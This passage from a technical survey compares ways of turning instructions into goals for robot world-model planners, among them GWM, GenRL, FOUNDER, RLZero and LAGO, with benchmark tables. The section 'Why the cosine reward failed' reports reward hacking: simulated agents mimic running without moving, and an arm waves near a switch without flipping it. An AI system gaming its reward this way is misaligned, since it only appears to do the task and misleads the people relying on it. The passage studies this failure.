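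The first row shows how well the score works with perfect predictions, so prediction errors lower GWM's result by about six percentage points. The version that predicted a single pooled embedding matched GWM on training tasks but did worse on new ones, perhaps because GWM's detailed latent state keeps track of where things are and when they move. The generated videos looked plausible but did not follow the commanded actions, so they were nearly useless for choosing among actions. The drawings alone did no better than chance because they do not show what happens to the cube.

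Drawing the actions also let GWM plan for an arm it had never trained on. It solved 83% of the held-out tasks using that arm's recorded motions.

The choice of embedding model matters at least as much as the predictor, because a good world model can't make up for embeddings that fail to distinguish the relevant futures. When given real future video, a two-billion-parameter version of the same embedding model solved 33% of the tasks, and another well-known video encoder solved none.

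### GWM on a robot arm

For tests outside WISER, the researchers trained a new predictor on about 75,000 recordings from Droid, the collection used for V-JEPA 2-AC, and about 35,000 simulated ones. They first checked whether the score could guide a search and not just rank good motions. CEM searched for a straight push that would move a named cube, using five rounds of 30 candidates. In 153 of 300 trials the arm moved the right cube at least three centimetres, and it never moved a wrong one.

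In the full system, a separate grasp network and motion planner propose 16 candidate movements spread over all the objects, without access to the instruction. GWM's score determines which object to pick up, and the grasp network's confidence then determines the grip. The researchers compared the system with the VLA π0.5, with TiPToP, which sends an image to one of Google's large VLMs to identify the objects, and with V-JEPA 2-AC, which received a goal image and chose from the same candidates as GWM.

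| System | Simulated tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | 70 of 70 | 55 of 60 |
| TiPToP | 66 of 70 | 52 of 60 |
| π0.5 | 37 of 70 | – |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with a goal image | 25 of 70 | – |

The figure for π0.5 counts any pick that lifted the object, even if the arm then dropped it. Under the rule applied to the other systems, π0.5 completed 7. In the simulated scene, GWM handled indirect descriptions such as "neither a toy nor a container", although there were only 14 instructions, all in one layout. The researchers also chose the camera after trying two. With the other camera, GWM completed 65, because it always missed "the yellow object", a banana that looked small and shadowed from that angle.

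The tests on the real arm used new objects, a new camera position and new instructions. GWM completed 29 of 30 picks and 26 of 30 placements, counted as separate attempts. Only two of the five failures came from choosing the wrong object or destination. Scoring 16 candidates took about 2.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card. For the mug, these results are good evidence that such a robot could work out which object to take and where to put it. They are much weaker evidence that it could obey "don't touch the vase", because no test asked for a particular route.

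### Similarity as a reward for training

Similarity scores were in use before anyone put them in a planner of this kind. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, a model that embeds single images and text, to train a simulated humanoid without a learned world model. The humanoid practised in the simulator, and its reward after each step was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

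The humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. These figures are for the best of four training runs, and one of the researchers judged the videos.

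The reward depended heavily on what the pictures looked like. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. The reward also depended on the size of the CLIP model: the humanoid learned to kneel every time with the largest one available, but never with three smaller ones.

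They also found a way to remove some irrelevant detail from the score. It uses a second sentence that describes the ordinary situation, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the ordinary sentence and the current picture, each scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

r = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the nearest point to s on the line through b and g. When α is 0 this is plain cosine similarity. When α is 1 only the change from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts, and the floor and the lighting largely drop out. Intermediate values mostly worked best, since the line may also leave out something relevant.

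A single picture cannot show whether the arm is putting the mug down or picking it up. RoboCLIP, an earlier method that *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes, therefore compares the sentence with a video of the whole attempt. The next section compares similarity scores with GenRL and LAGO, which turn the sentence into target states.

### Questions about the future

A similarity score is a single number for the whole request, so a low score doesn't show which part of the request the imagined future fails to meet. A VLM that generates text can judge each part separately.

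Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, fine-tuned a VLM with three billion parameters to take an image, a planned sequence of actions and a question about what will follow. It outputs the probability of each answer without generating a picture of the future. A task then consists of questions Qᵢ, desired answers Aᵢ and weights Wᵢ, and a plan's score is

Score = Σᵢ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ | image, actions, Qᵢ)

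For the mug, the questions might be "Is the mug on the shelf?", with the answer yes and a weight of 0.6, and "Is the gripper touching the vase?", with the answer no and a weight of 0.4. If a careful plan has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 for the desired answers, it scores 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.78. A faster plan with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, so the planner takes the careful one. Berg and colleagues also add up the scores at several points along a plan to favour early success. This would also lower the scores of some plans that touch the vase on the way.

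The weights bring back a little of the trouble with reward functions, though setting them all equal made little difference in Berg and colleagues' tests. A larger drawback is the training data. They generated questions and answers automatically from the exact positions of objects in a simulator, and those positions aren't available in a real kitchen. Another VLM could answer such questions from images with 87% to 92% accuracy, so it might replace the simulator as the source of answers, but they did not train on its answers.

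With a large search, the model solved simple reaching and separating tasks 97% to 100% of the time. The search was too slow for harder tasks, so the method took a plan from a policy trained on 300 expert demonstrations and improved it by gradient ascent on the score. This raised success from 14% to 82% at pushing one block to another, and from 45% to 76% at stacking cubes. A competing method, which generated video of the future and asked a VLM the same kind of questions about it, reached 45% and 47% respectively. When the search started from random actions instead, success on three pushing tasks was between 46% and 58%, so the model did not depend entirely on the demonstrations.

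### Descriptions of the future

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests FOREWARN, a system that keeps the world model and the VLM separate, on a real robot arm. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations of a task proposes 100 plans, which FOREWARN sorts into six groups. A version of DreamerV3 predicts the latent states that each plan leads to. A VLM fine-tuned on these latent states writes a short description of each future, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. The same VLM then reads the six descriptions and the instruction and picks a plan.

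The descriptions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 85% when the VLM received latent states from the real future. A VLM fine-tuned to describe the outcome from the planned actions, without a world model, was correct 37% of the time. GPT-4o, a general VLM without this fine-tuning, was correct 52% of the time even with real images of what happened, and it often got the point of contact wrong.

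Writing the descriptions out proved most useful when the instruction changed. In the cup task the original request was to serve water to a guest, which calls for holding the cup by the handle. The new one mentioned that the handle was covered in oil. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts at each task:

| Method | Cup, bag and fork: original instruction | Cup, bag and fork: new instruction |
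|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| Classifier trained to recognise success from the same latent states | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| FOREWARN | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |

The classifier had learned what success meant for the original instruction, so it presumably kept choosing the handle. FOREWARN could infer that oil makes a handle slippery, but it can only choose among the policy's six proposals. If none of them avoids the handle, even perfect judgment would not help. People also had to write FOREWARN's training descriptions by hand.

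Some agents predict the future in words. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) presents a model that watches a video and predicts later actions and changes as text. A trained critic then measures how far the predicted situation is from the goal. Such critics may not transfer well to new environments. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this critic and others on five text-based environments, from household chores to online shopping. Its measure of error is 0 when predicted and true progress rise and fall together, and about 0.71 when they are unrelated. The critic's error was 0.74, while assuming that every attempt makes steady progress gave 0.54. Shen and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which did well in familiar environments, but their error rose by 138% in new ones.

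Their own method, StateFactory, uses a language model instead of a trained critic. The model lists the objects in the present situation and in the goal, with attributes such as "location: on the table", and the score measures how well the two lists match. StateFactory's error was 60% lower than the critic's but only 8% lower than that of a language model asked to rate progress directly, so much of the benefit may come from using a capable general model instead of a specially trained one.

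### Reward functions written by a language model

A language model can also turn the sentence into a program that computes a reward. In principle, the owner then doesn't have to write the reward function for the mug and the vase. The owner could still read the program and change the penalty for moving the vase.

The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes the main systems. Eureka gives a language model a simulator's source code and a task description. The model writes several reward functions, an agent trains on each, and the model revises them after reading a summary of the results. Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This result is useful, but experts may not be very hard to beat, since many of those in Booth and colleagues' study chose bad rewards for a tiny grid. Another system, Language to Rewards, passes the reward function to a planner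 that uses model-predictive control, so it needs no new training for each request.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed the need for source code. Their system works from a written description and evaluates the results itself. They found that the average candidate reward function fails, so getting a good one requires generating and testing many.

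No matter who writes it, reward code still depends on measurements that aren't available in a kitchen. Someone would have to add detectors for the mug, the vase and the shelf, and perhaps for any new object the owner mentions later. Reward code is therefore a poor fit for an agent that has learned only from its camera, though it suits a robot with reliable object tracking better.

The methods therefore differ in what they require as well as in how they judge a future:

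| Method | Data and access | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | Video with actions, a model of the arm, the camera's position and a pretrained video-language encoder | About 2.5 seconds for 16 candidates |
| CLIP as a reward | A simulator to practise in and fairly realistic pictures | A training run for each sentence |
| Questions about the future | Questions with correct answers, and demonstrations for the harder tasks | 1.6 seconds per plan by gradient descent, but roughly 200 seconds with the large search |
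| FOREWARN | 100 demonstrations of each task and descriptions written by hand | 3.7 seconds to choose among six plans |
| Reward code | A variable for everything the reward mentions, and often source code | Usually several training runs, or a search for each plan |

### Scoring the plan as well as its result

All the planners above judge a plan by its predicted results. But some instructions, such as "Turn left, then go straight on", describe the movement itself. A planner can use such an instruction to rule out many plans before predicting their results, and checking the movement takes much less computation than generating video. *Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) judges plans by both their movement and their predicted results.

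Their agent first uses a policy to propose 128 plans from the instruction alone. A trajectory ranker keeps the eight whose movements best match the instruction. A large video model predicts what the camera would show during each of these, and a visual ranker scores the videos against the instruction and the scene. The agent then picks a plan, giving the trajectory score twice the weight of the visual score.

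To separate the contributions, they gave several selection methods the same eight randomly drawn plans:

| Selection method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% |
| Visual ranker | 28% |
| Trajectory ranker | 30% |
| Trajectory ranker plus a scorer that sees the scene but imagines nothing | 31% |
| Trajectory and visual rankers | 39% |
| Always choosing the best of the eight | 52% |

The two rankers evidently catch different mistakes. In the fourth row, access to the scene adds almost nothing by itself, which suggests that the improvement comes from imagining the outcome. A general VLM that judged the same imagined videos reached 26%, slightly below the specially trained visual ranker. The full procedure raised success to 60%, but the trajectory ranker alone reached 53% when it could choose from all 128 plans. Imagination therefore added seven percentage points and required eight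 generated videos for each decision.

The agent needs far more supervision than GWM. Wu, Dong and colleagues trained it on recordings from navigation, robotics, video games and driving, each paired with instructions that a VLM had written and people had checked. Its overall score, which averages success and closeness to the recorded path, fell from 63 to 51 out of 100 on datasets left out of training. The researchers never let the agent carry out its plans. They counted a plan as successful if it ended within about one step of where the recording ended and, for robot tasks, left the gripper in the right state, so a different but equally good solution could count as a failure.

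Tiresias also gives the instruction to the world model. This improved the videos and the choice of plans, but it makes the predictions harder to trust. In one example, the bathroom and sinks named in the instruction appeared in the imagined video only when the model received the instruction. A model given "put the mug on the shelf" could likewise imagine the mug on the shelf after actions that wouldn't put it there. GWM's predictor doesn't have this problem, because GWM uses the instruction only after the prediction is complete.

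## Translating a sentence or video prompt into target states

An agent can also use the sentence only once, at the start, to work out which states of its world model the sentence describes. It then has a goal in its latent space, much as it would if given a photograph, and can plan or practise without using a language model again. If the world model can decode its latent states into images, the owner can check how the agent has interpreted "Put the mug on the shelf" before the robot arm moves.

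The translation is hard to learn because there are no examples of it. A robot that has explored on its own has plenty of video, but nobody has described any of it in words.

### GenRL: from words to states by way of video

In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) solved this with InternVideo2, a pretrained model that gives a video clip and its description similar embeddings. InternVideo2 turns each eight-frame clip in the agent's recordings into one embedding of 768 numbers, and a world model similar to Dreamer's turns the same frames into eight latent states. A network called the connector learns from these pairs, without any text, to predict the eight states from the embedding.

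InternVideo2 also embeds sentences, and the connector should be able to turn these embeddings into states. But in models like InternVideo2, the embeddings of sentences and clips lie in separate regions, even when a sentence describes a clip perfectly. The connector has trained only on clips, so a sentence's embedding is unfamiliar input.

A second network, the aligner, corrects for this, and it also trains without text. The program takes the embedding e of a clip, adds random noise and trains the aligner f to recover the original by minimising

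‖f(e + noise) − e‖²

The aligner learns to move any point near a clip's embedding back onto that embedding. GenRL treats a sentence's embedding as a noisy version of the matching clip's embedding. This assumption is crude, but GenRL averaged 0.76 with the aligner and 0.17 without it, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an expert.

GenRL then trains a policy in imagination, as Dreamer does. The reward is the cosine similarity between each imagined state and a target state, after both have passed through a linear layer g:

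r = cos(g(s_imagined), g(s_target))

The two sequences must also line up in time. Suppose the agent is lying on the ground and the instruction is to run. The target states show running from the first frame, but the agent may need more than eight steps to get up. GenRL therefore slides the first eight target states along the imagined rollout to find where they fit best. If the best fit starts at step 12, it compares steps 1 to 11 with the first target state, which rewards the agent for getting closer to it. From step 12 on, it compares the steps with the target states in order.

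### Translating compared with scoring

Mazzaglia and colleagues also built WM-CLIP, which uses the same world model and InternVideo2 as GenRL but reverses the connector, so that it maps latent states to embeddings. The reward is the similarity between the embedding of the imagined future and that of the sentence. The Grounded World Model also scores futures against a sentence, but it searches instead of training a policy. The table shows some of the 14 tasks on which they compared WM-CLIP with GenRL.

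| Task | WM-CLIP | GenRL |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, run | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Stickman, stand | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Stickman, run | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Kitchen, switch on the light | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Kitchen, turn on a burner | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The best method without a world model averaged 0.41, so practising in imagination seems to have mattered more than the direction of the connector. GenRL is probably weak on the burner task because its target sequences tend to show slight movement even when the task is to reach a state and stay there. Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest using a single target state for such tasks, but they kept the same method for all tasks.

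The recordings contained no rewards, but many of them came from agents that had been trained with rewards. In the kitchen, 2.8 million of the 3.6 million images came from agents learning the same four tasks used in the test, and Plan2Explore collected the rest. The kitchen results therefore show that GenRL can use a sentence to find a behaviour that is already in its recordings, which is useful but easier than working out a new one. When told to open a cabinet that probably never opens in the recordings, the arm may reach for it but does not open it.

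The simulated bodies did better on tasks missing from the data, because random-looking exploration includes many ways of falling, kicking and standing up. When Mazzaglia and colleagues trained separate models on different parts of the walker data, only the full dataset gave better results than the varied exploration data. This is encouraging for an agent like Plan2Explore, at least when its task involves only its own body.

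The prompts also had to be worded to suit InternVideo2. The model is biased towards human actions, so the prompt for the four-legged robot was "spider running fast", and the prompt for sitting on the knees was "praying". It is also poor at distinguishing forward flips from backward ones, so flips in either direction counted as a success. GenRL makes such problems easier to find, because the user can decode the target states into pictures and reword the prompt before training the agent on the task. In the video game Minecraft, where scenes are much more complicated, these pictures showed the right kind of landscape but were too blurred for a precise task such as attacking a zombie.

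Training the model takes about five days on one older graphics card, and each new prompt then takes up to five hours. Mazzaglia and colleagues also tried starting the rollouts from states the model generated, so the agent no longer needed its recordings. This reduced the time per prompt to less than three hours with only a slight loss in performance, and the policy often stopped improving after half an hour.

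### FOUNDER: one goal state and a better distance

GenRL trains the agent to match a sequence of states. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead turns the prompt into a single goal state in the world model and trains the agent to reach it.

FOUNDER uses InternVideo2, as GenRL does, and borrows GenRL's aligner for sentences. Its mapping network takes the embedding of a clip and predicts the latent state at the clip's end. The network is also trained so that the clip's embedding can be reconstructed from the predicted state, which discourages it from discarding what happened earlier in the clip. FOUNDER's goal state includes the world model's memory of earlier images, so it can represent movement as well as a pose, whereas each of GenRL's target states describes one image.

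The other change is the reward. FOUNDER learns the temporal distance D from pairs of latent states in the recordings. If two states are c steps apart in a sequence of length T, the correct answer is c/T. If they come from different recordings, the correct answer is simply 1, the greatest possible distance. This is a crude rule, since two recordings can pass through the same place, but it gives the network examples of states that are far apart. The reward in an imagined state z for the goal z_g is

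r = −D(z, z_g)

Wang and colleagues tested this on 19 tasks. They also removed the temporal distance from FOUNDER and added it to GenRL to see which change mattered. The table shows the averages and the results for a few of the tasks, on the same scale as before.

| Task | WM-CLIP | GenRL | GenRL with temporal distance | FOUNDER with cosine reward | FOUNDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, flip | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.26 | 0.97 |
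| Cheetah, run | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Walker, run | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen, switch on the light | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen, turn on a burner | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Neither change helps much by itself. A single goal state with the old cosine reward works well for switching on the light but badly for running, and temporal distance improves GenRL in the kitchen but makes it worse at running. Combining the two changes is clearly better on average, but the gains are uneven. Half of FOUNDER's lead over GenRL comes from two tasks, the cheetah's flip and the kitchen light, and the two methods are nearly equal on the walker's tasks except standing.

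GenRL also scored lower in Wang and colleagues' tests than in those of its creators, Mazzaglia and colleagues. Its score fell from 0.46 to 0.00 for the kitchen light and from 1.00 to 0.62 for sliding a cabinet open. The averages are not directly comparable because the two groups used different sets of tasks and Wang and colleagues had to collect their own quadruped data. GenRL's advantage over WM-CLIP shrank to 0.03 in the second test, so the case for translating a sentence instead of scoring futures against it is weaker than it appeared from the first comparison.

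### Why the cosine reward failed

Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking, getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Their clearest evidence comes from tracking the version of FOUNDER with a cosine reward during training. Early on, the agents ran or walked fairly well. As training continued, the cosine reward kept rising while the true score fell. By the end, the agents moved their bodies as if running but stayed almost where they had started.

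An agent can be similar to the goal state just by looking like a runner, and covering ground adds little or nothing. The same may have happened to a GenRL agent in the kitchen, which waved its arm near the light switch without turning on the light. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that temporal distance helps because it captures how states follow one another, though it isn't obvious why distance to a single state should keep an agent running. Still, with the temporal-distance reward, the true score and the agent's own reward rose together on the three tasks for which they plotted both.

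Across episodes from seven tasks, the correlation with the true reward was 0.54 for FOUNDER's reward, 0.40 for WM-CLIP's and 0.12 for GenRL's. When the rewards were used to classify episodes as good or bad, every episode that FOUNDER's classified as good was good, but it recognised only 47% of the good ones. WM-CLIP's recognised 69%, but about four in ten of the episodes it classified as good were bad. FOUNDER's errors are probably less harmful, because missing a good attempt slows learning, whereas rewarding a bad one teaches the agent to repeat it. With a correlation of 0.54, though, the agent could still learn the wrong thing.

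FOUNDER also did at least as well as GenRL on five tasks in Minecraft, such as hunting cows and chopping trees. Its success rate was similar on two and higher on three.

### Showing a video instead

The connector and FOUNDER's mapping network were both trained on embeddings of clips, so a user can supply a short video in place of a sentence. Mazzaglia and colleagues tried drawings, AI-generated clips and real videos, some from unfamiliar camera angles, and found that GenRL did about as well as with language. Wang and colleagues repeated part of this test with both methods:

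| Video prompt and task | GenRL, video | GenRL, sentence | FOUNDER, video | FOUNDER, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing with raised hands → cheetah stands | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Drawing of a spider → quadruped walks | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Dog running → cheetah runs | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Man walking → stickman walks | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Opening a microwave → kitchen arm opens one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
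| Average | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

For both methods, video prompts did slightly worse than sentences on average, but not on every task. Eight frames of a drawn spider can still specify a task for a simulated robot, even though the robot's own recordings contain nothing like it.

Wang and colleagues then used clips of one simulated body as prompts for another. In 12 tasks, the cheetah, the walker and the stickman each had to run and flip when prompted with clips of each of the other two. FOUNDER did best on 11 of them and was the only method that could transfer a movement from the upright bodies to the cheetah. The team also recorded clips from a different camera angle. FOUNDER matched or beat the other methods on most of these tasks, and only FOUNDER learned to turn on the kitchen burner from a clip filmed from the right.

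They conclude that GenRL mainly matches appearance, while FOUNDER captures more of the physical situation. The results with simulated clips support this, but those with real videos are less consistent, since GenRL did better with the person standing and slightly better with the dog. Both methods take only a type of behaviour from the prompt. Unlike Demo-JEPA, neither translates a demonstration frame by frame, so a clip of the owner carrying the mug round the vase might lead only to a state with the mug on the shelf.

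### RLZero: imagine, look up, imitate

GenRL and FOUNDER both need hours of training for a new prompt. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, reduced this to about 25 seconds by giving the job of acting to a forward-backward (FB) model, which already contains a large family of policies. RLZero has three steps:

1. GenRL's aligner, connector and picture decoder turn the sentence into a short video of the agent doing the task.
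2. The program replaces each frame of the video with the most similar observation in the agent's recordings.
3. The FB model averages its features over the states behind those observations and follows the policy that the average identifies.

The second step is necessary because imagined frames can be blurred or physically impossible, and because the FB model in these experiments uses exact joint positions and speeds, which the recordings include but a picture does not. To find a match, the program embeds the frames with SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, and looks for the highest cosine similarity. It compares short runs of frames, usually three at a time, so that the match accounts for movement.

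The third step uses the imitation method of Pirotta and colleagues, with an imagined expert in place of a real one. Because this method matches state visits, the retrieved states do not have to form a possible movement. Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitating a specific set of states leaves less room for reward hacking than maximising a similarity score. This is plausible, but an FB model with a limited number of features can still confuse one behaviour with another.

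The researchers tested RLZero on 25 prompts, such as "do lunges" and "strut like a horse", for four simulated bodies. No true reward exists for strutting like a horse, so they used GPT-4o as a judge. In each comparison, it received frames from the tested policy and from a baseline policy trained on the similarity between images and the sentence, and chose the policy that better fitted the sentence. RLZero won 83.2% of its comparisons against the baseline, and GenRL won 76.8%.

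With five runs for each prompt, this is 104 wins against 96 out of 125, so the two methods are close. The judge also adds uncertainty, since Sikchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models of this kind agreed with people at most 79.3% of the time. They chose prompts that their small video model could plausibly illustrate, which probably raised both methods' scores. RLZero's clearer advantage is speed, since it takes 25 seconds per prompt and GenRL took three to five hours on the same type of graphics card. RLZero spends most of that time searching the recordings, which a specialised database could speed up.

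RLZero's data also came closer to pure exploration than GenRL's. For the cheetah, the walker and the quadruped, a curiosity-driven agent collected all five million steps. For the stickman, such an agent found few meaningful movements in ten million steps, so Sikchi and colleagues added two million steps from agents training with rewards.

The method can also skip the first step and start from an existing video. Using clips from YouTube and AI video generators, RLZero won 80% of comparisons against SMODICE, an earlier imitation method, for the stickman and all 35 for a three-dimensional humanoid. One of the humanoid's clips showed a cat doing a handstand. These results are less impressive than they look, because SMODICE barely imitated some of the clips and the humanoid's policies came from a model trained on recorded human movement. Many clips also showed a pose, such as a plank or the splits,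 for which the order of the frames hardly matters.

Sikchi and colleagues tested a shortcut that skips the imagined video and maps the sentence's embedding directly to an FB task vector. On seven prompts for the walker, the shortcut won 65.7% of comparisons with the baseline, while the full method won 91.4%. For "Run like a human", the shortcut won one comparison out of five, while the full method won all five. The video also makes failures easier to diagnose. For "kick" and "raise hands while standing in place", the imagined video itself was wrong. In other cases the video was fine, but the background misled the search, or the search failed to distinguish the walker's head from its legs, which look almost the same.

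This search would be harder in a kitchen. The recordings would have to include a scene similar to the mug being on the shelf, and an FB model that works from exact states would need the positions of both the mug and the robot's joints. Sikchi and colleagues note that an FB model could use images instead, but they did not test this.

### LAGO: subgoals from the world model's own predictor

Unlike these three methods, LAGO needs sentences that describe the agent's own recordings, which let it work out a series of subgoals for the current scene. Barbeau and colleagues train one network to make two kinds of prediction. Given the current latent state and an action, it predicts the next latent state, as any world model does. Given the current latent state, a sentence and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent state when the agent has completed that fraction of the remaining task.

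The examples for the second kind come from demonstrations. The program picks a moment j and a later moment k from a demonstration with G frames, numbered from 0, and calculates

ρ = (k − j) / (G − 1 − j)

If the demonstration has 101 frames and the two moments are frames 20 and 60, then ρ = 40/80 = 0.5. The network must predict frame 60 from frame 20, the sentence and ρ. Both kinds of prediction use the same measure of error, so every training batch can include both.

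This required 10,000 expert demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction, although LAGO does not use the demonstrators' actions. It learned the effects of actions from a separate set of 50,000 steps, mostly random movement with some noisy expert behaviour.

To carry out an instruction, LAGO predicts five subgoals, for ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It predicts each one directly from the present, so an error in one does not spread to the next. CEM then searches for ten actions that bring the agent near these subgoals, and LAGO predicts new subgoals each time it replans.

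### The soft-minimum cost

The obvious cost would add up the distance from every imagined state to every subgoal. But this would penalise a detour, because an agent going round an obstacle has to spend some time far from its final goal. LAGO instead asks how close the rollout comes to each subgoal at any point. If d_{h,k} is the squared distance between the imagined state at step h and subgoal k, the cost is

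J = Σₖ λᵏ · ( −τ log Σₕ exp(−d_{h,k} / τ) )

The expression in brackets is a soft minimum. It is almost equal to the smallest distance along the rollout when the temperature τ is very small, and it counts all the steps about equally when τ is large. The factor λ can give later subgoals less weight, though LAGO used λ = 1 except when moving a cube.

Suppose there is one subgoal and λ is 1. Rollout A passes close to the subgoal, with distances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Rollout B stays at a distance of 0.3.

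| Temperature | Cost of A | Cost of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.299 | A |
| τ = 1 | −0.780 | −0.799 | B |

A wins at the low temperature because it almost reaches the subgoal, while B wins at the high temperature because it is closer on average, even though it never gets near it.

The experiments show the same effect. Barbeau and colleagues built a grid world called Kingdom, where walls, characters and water are in new places each time and stepping into the water ends the episode. Its 30 instructions include "Reach the left of the dragon". With goals ten steps away, LAGO succeeded in 80% of trials at τ = 0.01, 10% at τ = 0.1 and none at τ = 0.3. In the two-room environment, where the route is simpler, it succeeded every time at all three values of τ. LAGO also did better in Kingdom with more subgoals, succeeding in no trials with one, 40% with three and 78% with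 five.

### Where LAGO's subgoals help

The main comparison in Kingdom included a cloning policy, which learned to copy the actions in the same demonstrations and received the same instructions. Temporal straightening and HWM, the planner with two time scales, received goal images instead. The last column shows LAGO's planner with subgoals taken from the true shortest path.

| Steps to the goal | Cloning policy | Temporal straightening | HWM | LAGO | LAGO with perfect subgoals |
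|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 56% | 78% | 11% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 15% | 1% | 84% | 98% |
| 14 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 76% |
| 18 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 39% |

LAGO's lead is largest at medium distances. Beyond ten steps its subgoals become less accurate, which is why replacing them with perfect ones helps so much. But even with perfect subgoals, LAGO succeeded in only 39% of the longest trials, so its movement predictions or its search must also be failing.

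The planners with goal images were at a disadvantage because most of the goals lay at or beyond the limit of their ten-step rollouts. LAGO, however, had learned from 10,000 demonstrations which way experts usually go. This explains how a sentence can be more useful to a planner than an exact picture of the goal, but it doesn't mean that sentences contain more information.

Barbeau and colleagues also tested a physical task, in which a simulated arm moved a cube to a given position. At the shortest distance, LAGO succeeded in 85% of trials and the cloning policy in 70%. Cloning did better at the two longest distances, with 45% and 40% against LAGO's 29% and 11%. Perfect subgoals would have raised LAGO only to 32% and 20%, so translating the sentence into subgoals was not the main problem. Barbeau and colleagues suspect that the world model predicts grasping badly, even though a simple rule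 already closed the gripper whenever it came near the cube. This matters for the mug, because a robot given the right target position still has to pick the mug up.

Training one network for both jobs may have improved its predictions of movement. With the same perfect subgoals and the same cost, LAGO's predictor succeeded in 76% of Kingdom trials at 14 steps, compared with 46% for a separately trained DINO-WM. The two models also learned the effects of actions from somewhat different data, but DINO-WM had more, including the demonstrators' actions.

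### Tests against vision-language rewards

Barbeau and colleagues also compared LAGO's subgoals with rewards from vision-language models. They gave these rewards an advantage by letting the planner test each action sequence in the simulator itself, while LAGO had to rely on a learned world model. The second environment, Scene, has a drawer, a window and a cube on a table.

| Source of the score | Kingdom, 6 steps | Scene |
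|---|---|---|
| PE-Core, a general image-text model | 6% | 0% |
| LIV, trained on robot videos | 9% | 13% |
| LIV, trained further on the same demonstrations | 53% | 49% |
| LAGO | 97% | 55% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because that version of LIV learned from the same examples as LAGO. In Kingdom, LAGO was far better. In Scene, the gap of about seven percentage points is little more than the uncertainty in LIV's result. The general models did so badly that most of the benefit may come from training on relevant examples. The Grounded World Model's results show that a good enough video-language model can score new tasks without such training, so these tests don't show whether translating or scoring is better in general.

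A reward model can also be too slow for a search that scores hundreds of rollouts. Robo-Dopamine, a large model that estimates a robot's progress, took 451 milliseconds per observation, while LAGO took 11. Barbeau and colleagues therefore tested Robo-Dopamine only on recorded episodes, by checking whether its reward rose steadily as the task progressed. For locking the window, the reward's correlation with progress was 0.69 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.97 for LAGO.

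An owner is unlikely to use the exact wording of the training instructions. To test LAGO on other wordings, Barbeau and colleagues collected 289 rewordings of 18 household instructions, such as "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner" for "put the moka pot on the stove". LAGO predicted the final state for each instruction, and they checked which of about nine real states from the same scene was closest to the prediction. The closest state was the correct one for every original instruction and for 79.2% of the rewordings.

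They then added 310,000 clips with instructions but no actions, taken from other robot datasets. Accuracy on the rewordings rose to 89.7% with a network of the same size and 94.6% with a larger one. The improvement was greatest for the rewordings least like the originals, where the same-sized network's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 76.1%. The test measures only how well the network identifies the goal, because the robot did not have to carry out the instructions. Still, the results suggest that people could improve this part of the system by describing ordinary videos, without recording motor commands.

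## What each kind of specification leaves undecided

"Put the mug on the shelf" leaves open where on the shelf the mug should go. A photo shows one exact place, but not whether another place would do. Better encoders and language models can't fully settle such questions, because the answers depend on what the owner wants and may not be in the words or the picture. But the agent can treat the specification as evidence of this and work out how strongly it supports each possibility.

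### Reasoning back from a choice

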